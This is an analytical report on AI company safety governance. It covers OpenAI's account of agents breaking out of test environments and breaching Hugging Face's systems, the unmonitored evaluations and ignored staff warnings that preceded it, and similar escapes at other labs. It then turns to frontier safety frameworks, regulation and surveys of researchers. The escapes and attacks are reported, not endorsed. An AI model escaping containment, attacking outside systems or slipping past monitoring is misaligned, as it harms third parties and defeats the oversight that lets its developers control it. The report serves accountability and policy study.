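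Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. This account comes from a New York Times investigation based partly on messages the newspaper had seen. Business Standard republished the investigation as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

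Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but recognised that it had to improve faster.

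The two employees are anonymous, so outsiders don't know whether they were builders or safety staff, but their role may not have mattered much. They noticed a weakness and reported it to people who could fix it, who decided that the schedule came first. Moving the two employees to another team would not have changed that decision, though giving them the power to delay the tests might have, if executives could not overrule them.

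The warning also proved largely accurate. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. There is also no record of how many other warnings the executives received or how many were groundless.

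In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee gave a similar account of the gap. The employee said the company closely monitored what agents did on its internal coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. The employee added that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

### Who knew and who decided

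OpenAI's account of the following weeks describes decisions in unusual detail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the details of the June alert, based on the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who had the information | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents breaking the restrictions of their test environment | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
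| 27 June | On-call staff received an alert about suspicious activity | They decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident | It fixed the weaknesses it had found, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Security staff received another alert | OpenAI began to stop the tests, and the next day it linked the agents to the breach |

OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

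The May and June decisions failed for different reasons. In May, people noticed the problem, but the information did not reach those who later needed it. A better structure might have prevented this failure of communication between teams. In June, the alert reached people who could respond. They seem to have been able to stop the test but judged that they didn't need to. More authority would not have helped them unless they also had the information from May or a rule requiring them to stop when in doubt.

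The reorganisations that summer did not cause any of this. Chen's memo putting safety under research became public on 10 July, when the breach was already under way, and the disputed change to Preparedness came after that. The older reorganisations might have contributed, for example by removing people who would have recognised the signs in May, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

As part of its response, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. When responders receive one of the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it, so an engineer on night duty does not have to persuade an executive concerned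 about the launch date. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its more capable models can use tools.

OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company delayed the release of its next model, Astra, over concerns that hackers could misuse it. In September OpenAI said it did not think the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). So the company could delay when its leaders wanted to. Delaying risked losing ground to competitors, but the executives who prioritized the schedule before the breach still had a choice.

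### An outside investigation with limits

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. METR thanked the company for about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and called the arrangement an "excellent precedent".

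Like the factories in Gujarat, OpenAI chose who would check it. It asked the investigators to look at 7 to 13 July, which covered most of the attack but came after the late May sighting, the June alert and the decision to restart testing. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms of the audit. That week was a sensible choice for studying the agents' behaviour, which was the investigators' main focus, but it means that no outsider has examined how staff and managers handled the earlier signs. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of those decisions and on what employees told reporters.

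OpenAI has not always volunteered such information. According to Nolan (2026), it confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents had targeted a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error", releasing products and then fixing problems as they appeared. He thought this approach guaranteed occasional failures, and that the failures were growing with the models' abilities.

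Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, but he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He said he had not stayed to push for changes because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company. These remarks come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which took them from TechCrunch's report on his essay.

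Pusateri replied for OpenAI that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed improvements to security, training, monitoring and the use of outside evaluators. OpenAI had paused some training by then, so his reply was accurate about the months after the breach, but Robinson was describing three and a half years, most of them before the breach.

His essay suggests that commercial pressure and missing expertise mattered more than the position of the safety team. Robinson already worked in safety and wrote about the tests for the public, but writing the report on a launch is different from deciding whether the launch goes ahead. Joining the builders' team would not have given him more time. He is a self-selected witness who hired a public relations firm before speaking out. However, the two employees' emails, written before anyone knew about the breach, support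 his description of a rushed company.

Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch did not report any link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. If the allegation is true, the dismissals may have been ordinary discipline, but they could still make safety staff who are unsure what they may disclose more reluctant to raise concerns.

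### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. Companies sometimes detected these incidents partly by luck. Booth reports that Anthropic discovered one, involving Claude Mythos, when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. After disclosing its own breaches on 30 July, Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That decision was easier than the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced in June, because by July the industry knew about the Hugging Face incident.

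These companies organise their safety work differently, so OpenAI's arrangement alone can't explain why such incidents happen. They all compete to release models quickly and have trouble containing models that are good at hacking. OpenAI has had the most incidents that it classed as concerning, according to 杨's summary. Kokotajlo blamed this partly on poor security and careless training there, though he thought the other companies were not much better. But after the breach, OpenAI also searched its records and published what it found, and a company that tested or searched less would have fewer incidents to report.

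Comparing the four companies will not separate the effects of placement, authority and competition, because the companies differ in too many other ways. OpenAI's 30-minute rule offers a better chance because it changes the authority of on-call staff on a known date. For the periods before and after the rule, OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts its staff received, how many led to a pause, and how often a manager restarted the test before anyone had found the cause.

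## Who writes the rules for AI companies

The leading AI companies write most of the safety rules they follow, as OpenAI did with the 30-minute rule for its staff. Some of these rules cover technical questions, such as how to test whether a model can find security flaws. Others set how much danger the public should accept, and knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide that.

The companies' own thresholds for harm vary widely. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes both definitions. The financial figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and no experiment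 on a model could show which is right.

Rule-makers still need builders, because a rule can't protect people if nobody can carry it out. Suppose a law required that attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time. A builder would ask which attempts count, since skilled attackers succeed far more often than unskilled ones. But builders also gain from loose rules, and the people a bad decision would harm take no part in making it. An American committee drew a similar distinction in 1983, when it separated risk assessment from risk management.

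Having a company's policy specialists write the rules solves only part of the problem. They know more about law and politics than builders do, but they have the same employer. Some also work close to its lobbyists, as Google's responsibility team would after its move to global affairs.

### What biologists decided at Asilomar

The standard example of scientists writing their own rules is a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, nearly all scientists, then met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume.

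They matched the precautions to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were to postpone a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that built on this plan, and researchers had to follow them to keep their grants. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

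The scientists' idea of using weakened bacteria is a good argument for involving builders, because few legislators would have thought of it. The scientists also accepted limits that turned out to be stricter than necessary, which would be surprising if they were writing rules to serve themselves.

A few months later, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The organisers had also limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Later critics, such as the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut, have argued that this let the experts decide which questions counted as risks before anyone else could take part.

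Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon tried another method. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of whom had no scientific training in the field. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed under the federal guidelines with some extra conditions. Ordinary residents were able to decide what risk their city should accept, using rules that experts had drafted.

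Asilomar is therefore better evidence that builders can design workable precautions than that they should decide how much risk is acceptable. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Most participants were academics, who could lose a discovery through delay but not billions of dollars, and one public agency funded much of the research and could enforce the agreed precautions. No funder has similar power over the leading AI companies.

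### From threshold to signature at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company divides up these decisions today. One of the risks it covers is AI that speeds up its own development, and a model heading for release goes through five steps:

1. **Setting the threshold.** OpenAI chooses which risks to track and writes the thresholds itself. For self-improvement, the most serious one is a leap as large as that from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that point until it has adequate safeguards.
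2. **Testing.** Staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections.
3. **Judging the results.** The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and advises on the risk that would remain.
4. **Signing the release.** OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision, "including accepting residual risks". It can also decide without the group's participation.
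5. **Review.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and reverse a decision.

People with different jobs handle the tests, the advice and the decision, which protects against builders evaluating their own work. But all five steps take place inside OpenAI. Outside testers check the safeguards only if the company thinks it necessary. The people who accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf also run the business that gains from the release. The board committee is the main check on them, and it depends on the company for information.

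### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They scored each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks and governing the whole process, and each of these four areas had equal weight. A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention the practice, and 100% meant that it met the highest standard. Vague promises ("we may consider") scored lower than firm ones. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

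The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. The table shows the five companies with a published figure for "speaking up", which measures how well the framework protects staff who report problems.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
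| xAI | 16% | 16% | 75% |

Google DeepMind scored only 12% on governance and Meta 15%. Ten of the twelve companies had reasonably clear procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but the companies did much worse on independent review of those decisions. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

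Anthropic did well on protecting staff who speak up because it had promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not promise them protection from retaliation. Such promises make people more likely to report hazards. They would not have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, because executives read that warning and carried on.

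A company that copied the best governance provisions from its competitors would score 75% on governance, so most companies could improve without inventing anything. The best provisions for analysing risk would add up to only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to analyse risk well.

The scores measure written promises, and some companies break theirs. xAI released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised in its framework. A company with careful practices but a short document would score badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The evaluation also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

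None of the companies documented how it had settled on an acceptable level of risk, and nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input on what that level should be. Several also measured risk partly against what competitors were doing, so if one company lowers its standards, others may be able to lower theirs without breaking any promise.

### The objection that developers mark their own work

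*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) turns this into a general argument against the frameworks, based on two definitions from engineering. Safety is freedom from risk that society does not tolerate, and it belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it. Security means enforcing a boundary that somebody has drawn. A gun locked in a cabinet that only its owner can open is secure, but whether the neighbours are safe depends on the owner, the law and much else.

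Singhal argues that, by these definitions, the frameworks provide security. The developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. A model can stay within all of its developer's limits while its users, or the tools connected to it, still cause serious harm. The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has trained the model to have good judgement.

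The paper also objects to saying that a model "went rogue". People wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers, drafted the principles it learned from and set the thresholds, so a failure usually means that some of them did not foresee a situation. Singhal wants incident reports to record who decided what, as well as what the model did. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face breach partly did this, but it described teams rather than naming managers.

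Singhal concedes that the frameworks already cover some deployment risks and assign duties to staff, and that safeguards on the model are necessary. Singhal makes a claim about definitions and leaves open how well the safeguards work, which limits how much the paper can prove. A filter that stops someone from designing a virus lowers the risk to the public whether one calls it safety or security. But the point about who decides doesn't depend on the definitions, and the SaferAI scores support it.

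Laws that rely on companies' own frameworks can make this worse. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though lawyers do not yet know what counts as a breach. Companies may therefore make fewer or vaguer promises to reduce the risk of a fine, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

One of Singhal's remedies is to give developers a choice. They could register their training practices with a public authority and be judged against a common standard, or keep those practices closed and have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. The second option would be very hard on developers, because it is difficult to prove that a chatbot played no part in a harm, but the threat of it might still persuade companies to register.

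### How the EU code divides responsibility

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about who should do what inside a company. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and divides the management of severe risks into four responsibilities.

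| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing the whole process | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research and product development, and the managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
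| Checking that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A company that follows this plan counts as having met that part of the code. A company can also choose another arrangement that suits its structure, as long as it clearly assigns all four responsibilities.

The plan makes the builders' managers responsible for the risks they create and assigns someone else to watch them. The Columbia investigators wanted a similar arrangement for the shuttle. An executive in charge of both research and safety, like Mia Glaese at OpenAI, could not fill the third role in the table. Neither could a chief science officer who is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, as Jared Kaplan became at Anthropic. Either company could still comply by assigning the monitoring to another executive.

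The code also requires companies to give the staff who assess risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to reach an unbiased view. Companies must provide enough people, money, information and computing power for the work. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it lacked computing power. Companies may not retaliate against staff who go to the authorities with well-founded concerns about severe risks, and they must tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year.

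Qualified outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable, since few people can test these models, but it gives companies little reason to help train more evaluators.

Even here, the company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It has to justify the choice in writing and send its framework to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator sees more of the reasoning than the public does under most voluntary frameworks.

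### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies also try to shape the rules that governments write. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that governments should regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests. The company also urged Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

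On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

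Outside evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026) made the fullest criticism of the draft, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim found it weaker in two main ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. The evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Blocking a dangerous model would also be very difficult, because the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

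Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The trial in Gujarat supports this worry. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants to be hired again next year. Anthropic's draft didn't include the random assignment or the central fund that the researchers introduced in Gujarat.

The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. Hashim thought the draft was written by a company that a capricious administration had already targeted, and a judge can stop officials from blocking a model as political punishment. But judges are not experts on AI either, and a court new to the case may be slow to act against a danger that is by definition imminent. A bill could let officials impose a short suspension immediately and have a court review it within days.

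Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act in the provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Builders probably know more about all three than congressional staff do. The complaints were mostly about who could overrule the company, a question in which Anthropic has an obvious interest.

The draft's other problems were more serious because it would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and it acts much more slowly than AI develops.

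Anthropic first responded that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then gave a longer reply, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said the text put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see them, and left out some things Anthropic wants in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that offering such a text as a starting point for negotiations was itself the problem.

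In December Amodei said he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said the team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the document's language on state laws was too broad, but that Anthropic's position had not changed.

If so, the company's stated policy was decoupled from the work of its staff. The head of the company had publicly asked for a regulator like the FAA, and a specialist team then gave lawmakers a much narrower proposal. This doesn't show that builders would have written a better bill, since they have the same interest in avoiding a hostile regulator. But if a company asks its policy specialists to write laws, someone who understands the risks and has the authority to object should at least read the draft before lawmakers do.

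### A standards body without a government

The leading companies also plan to write rules together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for advanced AI on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

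Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted to work with the government. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

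The new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into detailed standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. The SaferAI evaluation found the frameworks weak in all these areas. A common standard could also ease competitive pressure, because a company that delays a model to meet it would know that its rivals have to meet it too.

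The founders have not decided whether the body should test models itself, as a centre in the Commerce Department already does, or who must take part. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly available models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the standards will keep smaller competitors out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was among those under discussion for scientific adviser, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

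Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned standards authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA. An AI body without government oversight would have no regulator to review its decisions and no compulsory membership, so a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

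## Whether AI researchers reflect on the goals of their work

As long as AI companies write most of their own rules, it matters a lot whether the people who build the models think about what the models are for. In surveys, most AI researchers agree that their profession should worry about the harm AI could do. Yet most of the field's influential papers never mention a need that the research might serve. The surveys probably give more reason to trust builders with safety and policy work than the papers do.

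### What researchers say in surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey took place in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so its policy results, published in 2021, are a useful baseline. Most respondents wanted the field to prioritise safety research, and most wanted research institutions to review papers for possible harm before publication.

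Few of the AI researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed seem to have expected a catastrophe. When asked how AI that can do nearly all human work would affect humanity in the long run, the median respondent gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance to an extremely good one.

Later surveys appear to contradict each other about extinction, mainly because their questions differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, as Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

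A team at University College London (UCL) instead let researchers name their own worries. It published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and a fuller analysis in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). For the later paper, the team sorted 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the loss of jobs (7%).

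O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention safety researchers and the media give to extinction. But respondents could name only one main worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but considers a flood of fake news nearly certain could reasonably name the fake news, so both surveys could be accurate about the same people. The 3% also excludes related categories, such as keeping AI under control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and loss of human agency (1%). The five categories total about 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one.

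The UCL answers are more useful as evidence of what researchers reflect on. Nearly a quarter concerned what other people do with AI, such as using it to commit crimes or trusting it blindly. These researchers have noticed effects, which is the lowest level of reflection, but they named effects caused by users. Fewer worried about things closer to their own work, such as hype (5%) or development for profit (3%), and under 1% named the norms or direction of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues see some signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

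They also found evidence against this. Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. But 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, and many of them may have been thinking of companies when they agreed.

Field's own survey has a similar ambiguity. Of its 111 respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated but still deserves attention. However, agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned does not commit a respondent to doing anything about their own project.

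Field also asked how well people knew some basic ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Among respondents, 63% had at most heard the name, and only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

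Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. A builder could also think for years about surveillance or unemployment without coming across the term.

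### Who answers and who doesn't

All these studies depend on the minority of researchers who reply.

| Study | People invited | Replies counted | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019–20 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, including people who gave up or did not consent.

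Few people replied to Field's survey, so the 77% who agreed with the statement are about 85 people, or 8% of those he emailed. Support among everyone he emailed could be anywhere from 8%, if all those who didn't reply disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, was invited to the 2023 survey but did not take part. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Zhang and colleagues found some support for her guess about junior people. Their respondents had published less or been cited less than the people who did not reply, and were more likely to be academics.

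Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to their survey at similar rates. This is evidence against response bias in traits that researchers can look up, such as where someone works, but weaker evidence against bias in how much people have thought about the dangers of AI, which researchers can't look up for those who don't reply. Surveys are probably least informative about senior builders at the leading companies, whose reflection matters most for deciding who should do safety work.

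### What longer conversations add

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted work to two leading conferences. According to Stanford HAI, the Stanford University AI institute where Gates presented the results, the questions included what the largest benefits and risks of AI are and which beliefs the researchers would like their colleagues to hold. Gates also described the standard arguments about existential risk and asked for their reactions.

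Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If one conversation could do that, many of them had probably not thought the arguments through before. But some may have said so only to be polite to the interviewer, who had written to ask them.

Field tried something similar with texts, randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. A conversation may also work better than a reading because the other person can answer objections. But Gates had no comparison group, so we don't know how much of the 51% was due to the interviews.

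Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at a frontier AI lab and four more had done so previously. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried mainly that it would speed up every other risk and leave regulators and the public too little time to adapt.

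The lab staff said they often discussed this at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One was impressed that leaders raised such worries without being asked. Academics described nearly the opposite. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem, and another participant said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So an academic may think about a danger but leave it out of a paper to avoid ridicule.

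The researchers chose many of their participants because they had published on self-improving AI or because a colleague thought they had considered it deeply, so the 20 out of 25 figure can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Accounts of life inside the labs are more informative, and suggest that builders there have plenty of opportunity to notice and discuss the effects of their work. But a manager can much more easily welcome a discussion of the dangers of automating research than a proposal to stop doing it.

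### What papers leave out

The most detailed study of the purposes stated in AI papers began in Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), which examined highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane and five co-authors published the final results in 2022 as *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They read 100 papers closely and recorded which qualities the papers' authors praised in their own work and how those authors justified it.

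Most of the papers (71%) did not mention any societal need. Only 3% argued rigorously that their research would help to meet one, and most of the rest named a need with little or no argument. Just one paper discussed the harm its research might do. Authors praised performance most often, followed by building on past work, generalisation (working well on new data) and efficiency.

The researchers may have thought about the purpose of their work without discussing it in their papers. Conference papers have page limits, and reviewers mostly judge whether a method is new and works. Suppose two researchers invent a faster way to train neural networks and spend an evening arguing about who will use it. They gain nothing by including that argument in the paper, and a reviewer might object to it. They may also have little to say, because a faster training method could help with almost any use of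 AI. All 100 papers came out before 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

A sentence about social benefit isn't good evidence of reflection either, because anyone can write that a new image classifier may help doctors. Birhane and her co-authors dealt with this by separating papers that only name a need from those that argue for it, so the 3% figure is more interesting than the 71%.

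The most demanding level of reflection, changing the work itself, is the hardest to detect from published papers. A researcher who drops a project because it could do harm usually publishes nothing about it, so the papers might look much the same whether half the field dropped projects for this reason every year or nobody did.

Papers are better evidence of what the field rewards. Students learn to write by imitating highly cited papers. They would learn from these 100 that they have to beat earlier results but don't have to explain why anyone should want the improvement. Researchers who never have to explain this publicly may eventually stop thinking about it, though the study can't show whether that has happened.

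### Computer scientists writing about society

A much larger study suggests that computer scientists now do most of the AI research that does discuss society. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024. They used about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to train a program to recognise sentences that express an ethical value, such as fairness or safety, or deal with a social problem, such as hate speech. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications.

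| Authors of the paper | Average share of sentences about society | Share of all such sentences in 2014 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only computer scientists and engineers | 7.8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
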